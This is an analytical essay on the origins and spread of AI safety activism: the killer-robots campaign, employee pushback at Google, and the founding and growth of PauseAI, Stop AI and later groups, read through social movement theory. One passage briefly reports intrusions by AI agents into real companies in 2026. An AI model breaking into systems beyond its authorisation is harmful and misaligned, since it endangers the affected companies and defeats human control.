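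Belfield traces the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots back to at least 2004. In 2009 a few academics, including the British roboticist Noel Sharkey, formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before any army had them. A coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign in London in April 2013. Its coordinator, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, had worked on the campaign against landmines.

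That experience gave the founders two models. The first was the convention's 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which set a precedent for acting before armies used a weapon widely. The second was the 1997 treaty banning landmines. The convention works by consensus, which allows a single government to block an agreement, and when its members failed to agree on a full ban, sympathetic governments negotiated and signed one outside it. The new campaign could therefore press for talks in Geneva, knowing there was another route if those talks failed.

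In May 2013, a month after the launch, the UN's expert on extrajudicial killings, Christof Heyns, asked governments to halt work on such weapons until they had agreed on rules. In November the convention's members decided to discuss the subject, and the first meeting took place in May 2014.

The order of events supports the theory only in part. The forum was 33 years old when the Campaign began, so its existence cannot explain why the founders acted in 2013. The specific opening came seven months after the launch, when the forum decided to discuss autonomous weapons. Belfield believes that AI researchers played key roles in persuading arms-control groups to adopt the issue and in establishing the UN talks. The founders had a known forum to target, and they helped to create the opening there. Tarrow's version of the theory allows for this, because it holds that people respond to opportunities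 and then create new ones by acting.

They then chose tactics to suit the diplomats. Supporters spoke to delegates in private and sought publicity with a short film, *Slaughterbots*, in 2017. An open letter from July 2015 eventually drew signatures from 4,500 AI and robotics researchers. When governments replaced their informal meetings with a formal group of experts, campaigners addressed a second letter to the convention.

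Researchers also put pressure on one another. In April 2018, 50 of them said they would boycott the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology because they feared that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with the arms company Hanwha Systems. The institute soon pledged not to work on such weapons. This result came faster than anything the campaign had won in Geneva, and it did not require any government's consent.

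By 2020 there was still no treaty. Belfield thought the campaign's prospects resembled those of the landmine and cluster-munition campaigns at a similar stage. But he saw a difficulty in campaigning against weapons that armies had not yet deployed, because nobody could count the dead and injured as campaigners against landmines could. AI safety groups have the same problem when they warn of a loss of human control.

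The groups that warned about superintelligent AI had no equivalent of the Geneva forum. Autonomous weapons fitted into an established branch of law, with meetings, diplomats and earlier bans, but no treaty body had a mandate to regulate machines on the grounds that they might escape their makers' control. The founders also differed, since Wareham and her colleagues were professional campaigners backed by established organisations, while Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writers and researchers. The lack of a forum can help explain why early AI safety groups were institutes, but their founders might have set up institutes anyway.

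### Companies as targets

AI safety groups try to influence companies as well as governments, since companies decide which systems to train and release. Goodwin and Jasper warn that political process models work poorly for movements whose main opponent is not the state. The idea of an opportunity can still apply to a company if it means something that makes managers more likely to give way, such as a shortage of skilled staff, customers who might object, or a contract about to expire.

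Belfield, who worked at the Cambridge centre and so belonged to the community he was writing about, explained AI activism between 2013 and 2019 in two ways. He first treated AI researchers as an expert community whose members share beliefs about their subject, standards of evidence and a political purpose. Such experts are most persuasive when an issue is uncertain and important, and when they arrive early, have access to decision-makers and agree more among themselves than their opponents do. AI researchers met these conditions fairly well, but he expected their influence to decline from its peak as the issue became less new and more partisan.

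His second explanation was that AI researchers had unusual bargaining power as employees because companies could not easily replace them. Specialists with little experience could earn between $300,000 and $500,000 a year. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company because they thought its products might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers in general. Companies such as Google also depended on the goodwill of ordinary users, unlike the data company Palantir, which relied on large clients. However, few technology workers belonged to unions, and many had signed agreements that stopped them from speaking publicly.

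The clearest example is Project Maven, a US Defense Department project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google's part in it became public in March 2018. In April, about 3,000 employees signed a letter opposing it, and some resigned. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles for AI. In October, it withdrew from bidding for a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract.

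In Eisinger's terms, Google was a partly open system. Its employees could debate on internal mailing lists and address their managers directly, but they had no vote on which contracts the company accepted. Managers also had a convenient way to yield, since they could let the contract lapse without breaking it. This is an interpretation after the fact, and the concept of political opportunity is easy to stretch to fit a known outcome.

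Employees can act before the harm they fear occurs. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 disputes over AI systems. Individuals usually complained or sued after a system had harmed them, whereas unions, professional bodies and groups of employees often objected in advance on grounds of ethics or professional standards. Employees are therefore a likely source of pressure over catastrophic risk, which has to be addressed before the harm occurs. However, Pi, Lichner and colleagues chose well-documented, high-profile cases, so they probably missed many objections that managers ignored.

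They also found that victories were often partial or reversible, and Google's later conduct supports this finding. In August 2018, two months after the Maven decision, employees learned that the company was secretly developing a censored search engine for China. Two of them complained that fighting one project at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". In February 2025, Google dropped the promise in its AI principles not to develop AI for weapons.

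The employees who opposed Maven did not need a new organisation, because they already had mailing lists and could reach their colleagues and employer directly. Belfield described their arrangements as ad hoc. An opportunity inside a company may therefore lead to a letter or a walkout, where one in politics would lead to a campaign group. Less also remains afterwards, because the signatories may change jobs and nobody is responsible for checking whether managers keep their word.

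In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter on the speed of AI development. Belfield had wondered whether employees would lose their influence as universities trained more specialists and the community grew too large to agree. The letter suggests that many were still willing to act together, though signing a letter risks much less than resigning. The speed of development is also a harder problem than Maven was. Google could give up that contract by itself, but a company that slows its research alone may lose ground to its competitors. Employees who want the whole industry to slow down have to influence several companies at once or persuade governments to act.

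## Why protest groups first appeared in 2023

In the spring of 2023, people who did not work at AI companies began to demonstrate outside them. There is no record of anyone starting a group to protest against catastrophic risk from AI in the nearly 23 years after the Singularity Institute's founding. Then at least two appeared within weeks of each other. Neither had a large donor or a university behind it, and no new law or official forum explains the timing well. The most obvious remaining explanation is a trigger event.

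The sociologist Edward Walsh developed this idea in a 1981 article on Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979. Few people nearby had opposed the plant before the accident, but many joined protest groups soon afterwards. Walsh called the accident a "suddenly imposed grievance". Much of the discontent around the plant was new, rather than constant as McCarthy and Zald had assumed, and this explained why people protested when they did. They still needed resources to keep going.

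James Jasper uses "moral shock" to mean an event or piece of news that outrages people so much that they consider political action, even if they know nobody in a movement. In 1995 Jasper and Jane Poulsen compared animal rights activists with opponents of nuclear power. They found that shocks had brought many strangers into the animal rights groups, while the anti-nuclear groups had recruited more through existing social ties.

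An event can change how people feel about a danger (a trigger event), how likely officials are to listen (a political opportunity), or both. Looking at who responded helps to distinguish the two effects. If trigger events explain the protests of 2023, many of the protesters should have been newcomers, and groups should have appeared in several countries at about the same time.

### From ChatGPT to the first protests

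| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute publishes its letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| 29 March | *Time* publishes an article by Yudkowsky predicting that superhuman AI would kill everyone |
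| Late April | Joep Meindertsma launches PauseAI |
| 1 May | Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google becomes public |
| 19 May | Protest at Google DeepMind in London |
| 20 May | Protest at OpenAI in San Francisco |
| 23 May | Protest at Microsoft in Brussels |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on the risk of extinction |

Walsh's idea fits poorly because no AI system had caused a disaster like Three Mile Island. Jasper's fits better because people had new information about AI. They could try a capable system for themselves, and well-known scientists were saying that its successors might be deadly. PauseAI (2023) wrote in its press release for the Brussels protest that, according to a 2020 estimate, AI would pass university entrance exams by 2050, but GPT-4 had done so in March 2023.

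Hinton's departure and the extinction statement came too late to have caused PauseAI's founding in late April, but both probably helped with recruitment later. The Brussels press release cited Hinton, and PauseAI (2023) quoted the extinction statement when it announced a protest in Melbourne for 16 June.

The pause letter is a stronger explanation than ChatGPT's release, which is not sufficient by itself because it came almost five months before PauseAI's launch. The letter came about a month before the launch and, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), inspired the group's name. The organisers in San Francisco also named the letter as their inspiration, and the London organiser planned to hand out printed copies. UnHerd reports that more than 1,000 technology leaders and experts signed it, and by the Brussels protest PauseAI was claiming over 27,000 signatures. But GPT-4 appeared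 only eight days before the letter, so the dates cannot separate the model's effect from the letter's.

The letter also came from an existing advocacy organisation, so one of the likely triggers was a deliberate act by an older part of the movement rather than an outside shock like a reactor accident.

Triggers are easy to identify in hindsight. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go in front of a huge television audience, and no known protest group followed. The difference in 2023 may have been that millions of people were using the technology, or that respected scientists were calling for a halt just as the public was trying it. One successful trigger is too little evidence to tell which mattered more.

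The evidence fits the geographical prediction well. By mid-August 2023, PauseAI's supporters had protested in Britain, the United States, Belgium, Australia and the Netherlands. The prediction about newcomers fits less well. *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels* (Volpicelli, 2023) reports that Meindertsma said in May that most members had a background in AI safety or worked in technology. The events of that spring seem mainly to have persuaded people who were already worried to protest.

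### Which group acted first?

Brussels was the third city where protests took place, although PauseAI calls the Brussels protest its first public action and Fortune repeats this. PauseAI's own list of past protests, compiled by early 2024, includes earlier ones in London from 19 to 22 May and in San Francisco on 20 May. Volpicelli's report, published the day after the Brussels protest, also mentions protests in both cities.

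The first protest was probably in London. PauseAI (2023) planned to start at noon on Friday 19 May and hoped for up to 30 people. The organiser promised a lawful, humorous protest and suggested costumes. The group planned to spend Friday and Monday outside DeepMind. It would spend the weekend outside Effective Altruism Global, a conference where many people already worried about AI, so half of the planned protest was an attempt to recruit from the existing community.

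PauseAI's *San Francisco's 3-Day Picket* (2023) called the protest at OpenAI "the first protest in history to address AI safety", but according to the published schedules, another began a day earlier. Neither protest's document gives a turnout, and a smaller, unannounced protest could have come before both.

The Campaign for AI Safety, an Australian group, may have reached the public earlier through advertising. Its founder, Nik Samoylov, wrote a newsletter that a supporter reposted as *An update on the Campaign for AI Safety dot org*. It reported a test advertisement on two radio stations in Cairns, surveys about possible billboards, and $2,073.24 in the bank. Samoylov had noticed that the advertisement needed to mention AI several times because some listeners would tune in halfway through.

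The newsletter is undated, but it invited readers to suggest messages for testing, and the plan for the London protest linked to test results. The radio advertisement therefore probably ran before the protest, unless someone added the link to the plan later. It is unclear whether the Campaign was founded before PauseAI.

The two groups were soon helping each other. In June, Samoylov (2023) used *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* to ask supporters to sign his petition to the Australian parliament and join PauseAI's protest at Sam Altman's talk in Melbourne. *Go Mobilize*, a study of what AI protesters could learn from European campaigns against genetically modified crops, names both groups in its account of the first public protests. The Campaign for AI Safety probably made the first appeal to the wider public, and PauseAI held the first known protest.

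### Why PauseAI began in the Netherlands

Joep Meindertsma, 31, ran a software company called Ontola. He had begun to worry about AI after a talk by Nick Bostrom. After ChatGPT came out, he set up a group on the messaging service Discord and began to work on it full time. He told Volpicelli that the pace of AI progress scared him most because work on alignment was not keeping up. He wanted to get people into an "act" mode and have them contact their politicians.

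PauseAI now says it was founded in Utrecht in May 2023, but Volpicelli's report of 24 May describes it as a month old. Late April is therefore the better date for the launch, and the May date may refer to the first protests.

Five PauseAI members stood outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels on 23 May, while the company held an event on AI inside. One carried a placard that read "10 percent extinction risk is not acceptable." The group chose Microsoft because it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The timing was good for publicity because Google's chief executive was in Brussels that week and Altman was touring European capitals. Meindertsma had arranged to meet a European Commission official that day, but the meeting was postponed. PauseAI then had about 140 members on its Discord server and no sponsors.

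In its press release, PauseAI argued that governments had to impose a pause because companies would not stop voluntarily, as each feared losing ground to its competitors. A government acting alone would face the same problem with other countries, so PauseAI asked for an international summit. It also claimed that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that superhuman AI would end humanity. This figure probably came from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which most of the researchers contacted did not answer.

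One of several possible reasons PauseAI started in the Netherlands is its distance from the AI laboratories. Dutch activists were less likely than Californians to have friends or future employers at OpenAI. But volunteers in London, where DeepMind is based, protested before anyone did in the Netherlands. PauseAI's first listed Dutch protest was on 11 August. Distance may have made the group easier to found, but people near the laboratories were willing to join it.

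A more promising explanation is that some Dutch people were already concerned about existential risk. Ruben Dieleman, one of the five protesters in Brussels, worked for the Existential Risk Observatory, and its founder, Otto Barten, later joined PauseAI's board. These connections are evidence of early support, but they do not show that the Observatory had any part in Meindertsma's decision.

Climate protest was highly visible in the Netherlands at the time, with Extinction Rebellion repeatedly blocking a motorway in The Hague. Meindertsma may have learned from these protests, but there is no sign that he took part in them. Unlike Extinction Rebellion, PauseAI forbade its members to break the law.

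PauseAI's supporters went to DeepMind and OpenAI first, so nearness to Brussels is a poor explanation for the group's founding. Brussels was a convenient place for Meindertsma's own protest, though, because it is a short train ride from Utrecht.

The remaining possibility is that one person happened to act before the thousands of others in several countries who shared his worries. This explanation is hard to refute, but it is the most plausible on present evidence because starting a Discord server requires no local money, membership or permission.

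Better records could distinguish between these explanations. The server's earliest messages would show where its first members lived and whether they discussed Brussels before the launch. Letters or emails between Meindertsma and the Observatory from before April 2023 would support the network explanation, and evidence that he had attended climate protests would support the climate-protest explanation. It would be most useful to find people elsewhere who tried and failed to start a similar group that spring. If they failed because their friends worked at AI companies, distance from the laboratories would look much more important.

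### Why the Bay Area did not lead

San Francisco's first protest came only a day after the first one elsewhere. But a Dutchman had started the group that the San Francisco protesters joined, even though far more people concerned about AI risk lived in the Bay Area than in the Netherlands.

Many of those people knew employees of the companies or worked for them. This closeness shows in the notice for the OpenAI picket, where the organisers said they had "a lot of respect" for OpenAI's work and staff and thought the company was in a perfect position to support a pause. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, told Transformer that some people in AI safety still divide the companies into "good guys" and "bad guys", though he thinks they are all in the same race.

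Temperament may have mattered too. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, has said that protests are often small because people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

The community also had a strategic reason to stay quiet. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* explains that community members feared public attention would start a race to build superintelligence. They had some evidence for this, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. Private persuasion also achieved more than protesters could in 2023. President Biden's executive order that October set up reporting requirements for AI developers, and Britain's new AI institute hired experts from the leading laboratories to test their models. But Biden's successor cancelled the order, and the European Union has since delayed parts of its AI Act.

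The reluctance was still apparent in March 2026, when the Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men. A London march a month earlier had drawn more than 300. The London march was a joint event with Pull The Plug, which has broader aims, so the difference in turnout partly reflects who was invited. It still suggests that a city with many worried residents will not necessarily have a large protest.

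### The dispute over a mass movement

People in AI safety were arguing about public campaigning before the first protest. The supporter who reposted Samoylov's newsletter declared that the debate over whether to do mass outreach was over. One reader called this hostile and warned that clumsy outreach could damage later efforts. The supporter replied that there might be only a few months to secure a pause, and that waiting could be lethal.

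The policy writer Anton Leicht made the fullest case against a mass movement in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025. He points out that nobody yet knows which policies will work, and that useful demands must change as the technology does. A movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level would have been obsolete within two years. Experts can easily drop an outdated demand, but members of a mass movement may see dropping it as betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because they could judge their success by the fall in deaths, but AI safety has no comparable measure.

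Leicht also expects other causes to take over the movement. Few people will march over a technical argument about losing control of AI, so organisers will have to appeal to worries about jobs, the environment and inequality. Those worries are more widely shared and have clearer remedies, so they could come to determine the movement's demands.

His other objections concern credibility. In 2025, 99 US senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws. Leicht thinks they did so partly because public opposition to the ban looked genuine. If AI safety donors had been paying to organise that opposition, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as manufactured. He accepts that radical groups sometimes help moderate ones, but he thinks this works only if the public can tell them apart, which is difficult when they share funders. He would prefer narrow groups that represent particular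 people, such as Encode, which works with young people.

The senators' vote is weaker evidence than it appears. PauseAI campaigned against the ban, but Leicht says this did no harm because its contribution was tiny compared with that of the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon. So the episode doesn't show what happens when an organised AI safety movement plays a leading role.

Organisers answer that politicians will not wait for experts to agree. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI, and that whichever groups have organised will shape the result. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote Social Change Lab's report on AI, thinks that many technical and policy people underestimate the public. De Simone welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they support PauseAI's proposals, a condition meant to prevent the takeover Leicht fears. He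 also wants to avoid the party divisions that have hampered climate campaigns in the United States.

In a 2025 survey by the research group Seismic, existential risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. McCoy's allies conclude that AI safety needs a coalition to be heard. Leicht could use the same result to argue that a coalition whose members worry least about extinction will trade away demands to prevent it before any others.

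PauseAI's history is some evidence against Leicht's point about changing demands. In 2023 the group wanted to stop the training of models more powerful than GPT-4. It now wants to pause frontier AI until developers can prove it safe and the public can control it democratically. The group survived the change by making its demand more general. The broader demand keeps members together but leaves legislators to work out the details, which was part of Leicht's complaint.

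An attack in April 2026 gave more support to his fear of guilt by association. Someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack and said the man had never been a member of either group, but Fortune reports that both faced renewed scrutiny. Transformer argues, by contrast, that political organising gives angry people something better to do. One attack is not enough evidence to tell whether a larger movement would make violence more or less likely.

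Some prominent members of the older community have changed their minds about public campaigning. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky in 2025. The two met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in February 2026, and Soares spoke at the San Francisco march the next month.

### Stop AI and the hunger strikes

As AI protests became more common, some participants found them too mild. In February 2024, PauseAI and No AGI brought dozens of people to OpenAI's headquarters. According to VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI*, they were responding in part to a change in the company's rules on military use. The rule change was a much smaller trigger, a single company's decision that gave existing groups a reason to gather.

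Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter launched Stop AI later that year, after splitting from PauseAI over whether to break the law. Stop AI was founded more because of this disagreement than because of any public shock. The group blocked OpenAI's entrances. Its defence of the tactic, *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, cites a poll in which 63% of Americans wanted regulators to prevent superintelligent AI, but concedes that answering a poll takes little commitment. The blockades were meant to show people who held this view that they could act on it.

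Law-breaking brought attention and serious consequences. KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* reports that Reichstadter was in jail when the group's trial was due to begin in late 2025. Kirchner had recently left the group, and OpenAI had locked down its offices after threats that the authorities attributed to him. The San Francisco District Attorney separately announced that a jury had convicted a 68-year-old woman of trespassing and other offences after she chained OpenAI's doors.

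The hunger strikes of 2025 required less organisation than a blockade. That September, Reichstadter stopped eating outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi did the same outside DeepMind in London. They addressed the companies rather than governments, which hunger strikers usually address. *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI 'catastrophe'* (Waite, 2025) described the strikes as part of a global protest. According to Transformer, the protest also reached India.

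Trazzi fasted for about a week. He told Transformer that Gandhi had inspired him and that a short PauseAI protest had frustrated him, because he thought companies would respond only to people who came every day and were "actually annoying". Stop AI's founders had also turned to harsher tactics because they were dissatisfied with earlier protests. No sudden event seems to have set off the hunger strikes. Trazzi later organised the Stop the AI Race march.

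### The London march and Humans in Control

The London march took place on 28 February 2026. PauseAI (2026) quotes Joseph Miller, director of its British branch, as saying that each of its protests had been larger than the last. The organisers of the first London protest had hoped for 30 people, and the 2026 march drew ten times that number. Pull The Plug's supporters account for part of the growth.

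Humans in Control runs its public outreach more like an election campaign than a protest group. Its paid staff train volunteer leaders, who then recruit and train their own teams. Organisers call this the "snowflake" model. The volunteers give talks about AI in their communities, and the group is building teams in states likely to vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries. Candidates are still forming their views at that stage, so a volunteer's question at a public meeting may have more influence than it would later.

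Humans in Control pairs a charity with a sister body, which pays for the organisation's work with candidates. It accepts donations from ordinary employees of leading AI companies but not from their founders or top executives. It discusses jobs, data centres and child safety alongside catastrophic risk, so it will be a useful test of Leicht's prediction that worries like the first three take over.

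Vael Gates founded the group because grassroots work seemed to be missing from AI safety. A trigger event explains little about why it formed, and it plans its work around the electoral calendar. The group says it is too early to know whether its volunteers will stay and run teams without close supervision. A national day of talks planned for 14 November 2026 will be an early test.

### After the intrusions of 2026

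No new protest group is known to have formed in response to the intrusions by AI agents between July and September 2026, though PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups rose sharply. The intrusions look like a stronger trigger for protest than anything in 2023, because this time AI systems had broken into real companies.

Existing groups acted instead. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for the industry to slow down. Trazzi then announced another Stop the AI Race march, from OpenAI to Anthropic and on to San Francisco City Hall. He wanted the mayor and supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause on developing frontier models in the city. He presented this as a way to act while the federal government had not responded to the companies' calls.

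One explanation is that people start new organisations after a trigger event mainly when there are none to join. A frightened person in April 2023 had almost no group to join, whereas one in August 2026 could find PauseAI, Stop AI or Humans in Control in a few minutes. But PauseAI was a month old and had only 140 members when a major news outlet first described it. A group of that size founded in September 2026 could easily have gone unnoticed by early October.

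## How organisations spread to other countries

Protesters in Germany, Kenya and several other countries adopted PauseAI's name and main demand. The founding of these groups mainly shows that people there had heard of PauseAI, so we can learn less from them about what produces such groups than from a group that started because of conditions in its own country.

### Initiators, followers and channels

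In 1995 Doug McAdam divided movements into rare "initiator" movements, which set off a wave of protest, and the more common "spin-off" movements, which draw inspiration from them. *Spin-off movements* quotes the passage, which gives the American civil rights movement and Solidarity in Poland as examples of initiators.

Minkoff (1997), in *The Sequencing of Social Movements*, describes McAdam's view that early in a wave, activists who know each other pass on ideas and tactics. Later, he thought, the new way of organising becomes so familiar that people can adopt it without personal contact. One of Minkoff's examples is the National Organization for Women, whose founders wanted to lobby for women as the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People lobbied for black Americans.

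Minkoff thought this account neglected organisations. Using data on American civil rights and feminist activism from 1955 to 1985, she found that feminist protest increased as civil rights organisations became more numerous. Civil rights protest also encouraged feminist protest, but only when political conditions were favourable. She reasoned that lasting organisations provide experienced activists, contacts and money, and show that such groups can survive. But there may eventually be so many organisations that they compete for the same supporters.

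In *The Cross-National Diffusion of Movement Ideas*, McAdam and Rucht (1993) proposed that personal ties first lead activists in one country to identify with activists in another, and that most information then travels through impersonal channels such as the news media. They illustrated this with the American and German New Left.

The importance of personal ties varies between cases. Andrews and Biggs (2006) found that news reports were crucial to the spread of the 1960 sit-ins, in which black students in the American South occupied seats at segregated lunch counters. They found little evidence that social networks carried the sit-ins between cities.

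Spread through personal contact should leave different evidence from spread through the media. If personal contact mattered more, founders should have met members of the original group beforehand, and new groups should appear first where the original members already knew people. The new groups may also use training methods from the original group that outsiders would not see. If the media mattered more, groups should appear soon after news coverage, including in places without prior contacts, and should copy what the public can see, such as slogans and placards.

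Groups can also resemble each other without copying. Movements may be responding to the same international event or opportunity, or their countries may have similar political systems (Giugni, 1998, *The Other Side of the Coin*). Protest against nuclear power, for instance, peaked in Germany, Italy, Switzerland and the United States between 1975 and 1977. Similar timing is therefore weak evidence of copying unless there is also a record of contact or borrowing.

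### PauseAI's growth from 2023 to 2026

After the first protests of May 2023, PauseAI listed one outside the United Nations building in New York on 3 June and an "international protest" on 21 October. It labelled two other protests, in London and San Francisco, "not officially PauseAI", so people outside the organisation were already acting on similar concerns.

On 13 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit, PauseAI's supporters protested in thirteen countries, including Brazil, Germany and Norway. The event was smaller than the number of countries suggests. TIME's *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (2024) counted about 20 people in London, one of the group's oldest bases. In February 2025 PauseAI coordinated protests for the Paris summit, which by its own account added Kenya and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

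The shared Monday date across thirteen countries suggests central coordination around an international summit, since separate local events are unlikely to have led people to choose the same day. This combines two of Giugni's explanations, because the summit provided a common occasion and PauseAI told people how to use it.

PauseAI also made its protests easy to copy. In its guide, *Organizing a protest*, it tells volunteers to choose a clear demand and offers help with a press release. Volunteers who can edit the website may copy the file for an earlier protest.

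Protests did not always lead to a lasting group. By February 2026 PauseAI named leaders of chapters in Australia, Canada, Czechia, France, Germany, Kenya, Nigeria, Romania, Serbia, Spain, Sweden and the United States, and listed the head of its British branch separately. Brazil, Norway and the Democratic Republic of Congo had hosted protests but were not on the list. Nigeria had a chapter, but PauseAI does not name it in its summary of the two international protests.

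PauseAI says that new chapters often depended on one or two volunteers, and that some ended when those people became busy or moved away. The list of chapters therefore understates how many people tried to start one.

Minkoff's emphasis on organisations fits this history better than the idea that success inspires imitation. PauseAI's protests had not stopped the training of any advanced model, but the organisation had survived and could help newcomers.

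### How five national groups began

The French group is the best documented. Maxime Fournes was a machine-learning engineer who became worried after OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in 2022. According to PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*, he took a sabbatical to consider what to do and joined PauseAI in November 2023. He then spent most of two years building the French group without pay. There is no sign that he knew Joep Meindertsma beforehand or that an event in France prompted him. He joined in the month of the Bletchley summit, but he attributes his decision to the progress of AI, which people everywhere could see.

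PauseAI France is one of PauseAI's strongest chapters, with more than a hundred paying members and its own employees by mid-2026. This is surprising given France's record of protest in new movements such as the peace and ecology movements. Giugni reports that between 1975 and 1989 these movements drew 43,000 participants per million people to demonstrations and similar actions in France, compared with 143,000 in the Netherlands and 168,000 in Germany. He attributes the low French figure to the country's political system and the dominance of older conflicts between left and right. At PauseAI France's small scale, a full-time volunteer probably mattered more than national habits of protest.

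In Germany, PauseAI relies on personal contact to start local groups. Organisers look for a leader among existing volunteers or in effective altruist and AI safety circles. An experienced volunteer then travels to the city to help with leaflets and the first meeting, and the new group joins a monthly call with the other groups. This explains how the organisation spread between German cities, but not who first brought it to Germany or whether they knew the Dutch founder.

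PauseAI Belgium is the clearest case of a group that began through a meeting. About 80 people from fifteen countries attended a PauseAI training conference in Brussels in early 2026, and some of them founded the group within weeks. Meindertsma's protest in Brussels almost three years earlier and the long debate over the EU's AI Act had not produced a lasting chapter there.

Little is known about the founding of PauseAI Kenya, which Seth Momanyi Ouko leads. There is no sign that it grew out of the campaign by workers in Kenya who moderated content and labelled data for foreign technology companies, and who had begun to organise in 2023. The February 2025 protest was timed for a summit in France.

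PauseAI's supporters had protested in San Francisco before the organisation had much formal structure, so its American branch, PauseAI US, was never simply an overseas office of a Dutch organisation. In 2026, a critic complained that PauseAI had played down its shared history with PauseAI US, and PauseAI promised a fuller account.

These cases partly reverse the order that McAdam described. In 2023 Meindertsma recruited strangers through a Discord server, and single volunteers then started groups in their own countries. Training conferences later created the personal ties that led to the Belgian chapter. Discord is hard to classify, however, because strangers can join it and become acquaintances there. Some early members may also have known each other through effective altruism, in which case McAdam's order would hold.

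### How professional groups spread

Professional AI safety groups have spread mainly through people who studied, worked or sought funding in the same places. Effective altruist groups introduced students in many countries to the same reading and career advice. Fellowships then gave some of these students a temporary research post and a supervisor in the field. A former fellow who wants to start an organisation at home already knows possible colleagues and knows which donors to ask.

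In France, the research and policy centre CeSIA grew out of EffiSciences, a student association that taught courses on AI safety. PauseAI France concentrated on demonstrations, press interviews and letters to politicians. Both drew on ideas from abroad, but CeSIA needed specialists and money for salaries, while PauseAI France could start with volunteers.

The professional route can also hold back the spread of organisations, because newcomers have good reason to move near the field's funders and employers. A student from São Paulo may leave for London or San Francisco and never start an organisation in Brazil.

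Shared funders make it harder to tell whether groups are independent. Two institutes may choose similar projects because one imitated the other, or because both knew what their shared donor wanted. A grant application written before the second institute opened would be better evidence of the reason than the similarity between their programmes.

PauseAI's chapters openly belong to a federation. Each adopts the federation's common values, public positions and code of conduct, and the central organisation can withdraw a chapter's permission to use the name. PauseAI introduced this system during a reorganisation that began in December 2025, so this description fits the later chapters better than the informal groups of 2023.

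### China

China has some of the world's leading AI companies but no known independent protest group concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. Legal restrictions are an obvious reason. Organisers of a demonstration need police permission, and an association normally needs an official sponsor before it can register with the civil affairs authorities. Since 2017, foreign nonprofits have had to register an office with the police or work through a Chinese partner under a temporary permit.

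A PauseAI chapter in China would face all these obstacles, because it would be a membership group that holds protests and takes its name from a foreign organisation. China also blocks Discord, where PauseAI recruited its first members.

Research on other movements supports this explanation. Giugni argues that activists are unlikely to adopt civil disobedience where the authorities strongly repress illegal action, even if they identify with protesters elsewhere. In *Direct Action, Deliberation, and Diffusion*, Wood examines why tactics from the 1999 Seattle protests spread to some cities and not others, and emphasises whether local activists could discuss the tactics together and experiment with them. In China, people can learn about a foreign protest, but holding an open meeting about repeating it would be risky.

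Concern about AI safety has taken another form in China. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation founded by Brian Tse, advises on AI safety and governance, publishes research on Chinese policy and arranges contacts between Chinese and foreign experts. It probably dates from about 2020. It calls itself a social enterprise, which is not a separate legal form in China, so it is probably registered as a company. If so, it would not need an official sponsor. The company register could confirm its founding year and legal form.

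Tse had been affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI when it was part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His case is consistent with ideas spreading through personal contact, although he did not open a branch of the institute.

The computer scientist Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, has helped to convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western experts have issued joint statements on catastrophic risk and "red lines" for AI development. Yao and other senior figures also helped to set up the China AI Safety and Development Association in 2025. It serves as China's counterpart to government AI safety institutes abroad, so it is not an independent pressure group.

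Officials have been receptive to these experts. At a meeting in 2024, the Communist Party's leadership called for systems to oversee AI safety, and a national framework in 2025 added loss of control to the risks it covered. China is therefore fairly open to expert advice on AI safety but closed to independent campaigning, which favours bodies like Concordia AI and makes a Chinese PauseAI unlikely.

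Besides repression, public trust in AI is another possible explanation. An Edelman poll reported in November 2025 found that 87% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. If the poll is accurate, a protest group in China might struggle to recruit even if it were legal. But people who cannot campaign against a national priority may also be less willing to criticise it in a survey.

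PauseAI said in mid-2026 that it had not yet built an organised presence anywhere in Asia. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are democracies that allow demonstrations and have advanced technology industries, so the absence of chapters there must have causes other than limits on protest or a lack of such industries. Some of those causes may also apply in China.

### India

In India, language and law are weaker obstacles. Many Indian technology workers use English, and the country has a large software industry and a long tradition of public protest. It also hosted an international AI summit in February 2026. Under political opportunity theory, we would expect at least an attempt to found an advocacy group around the summit.

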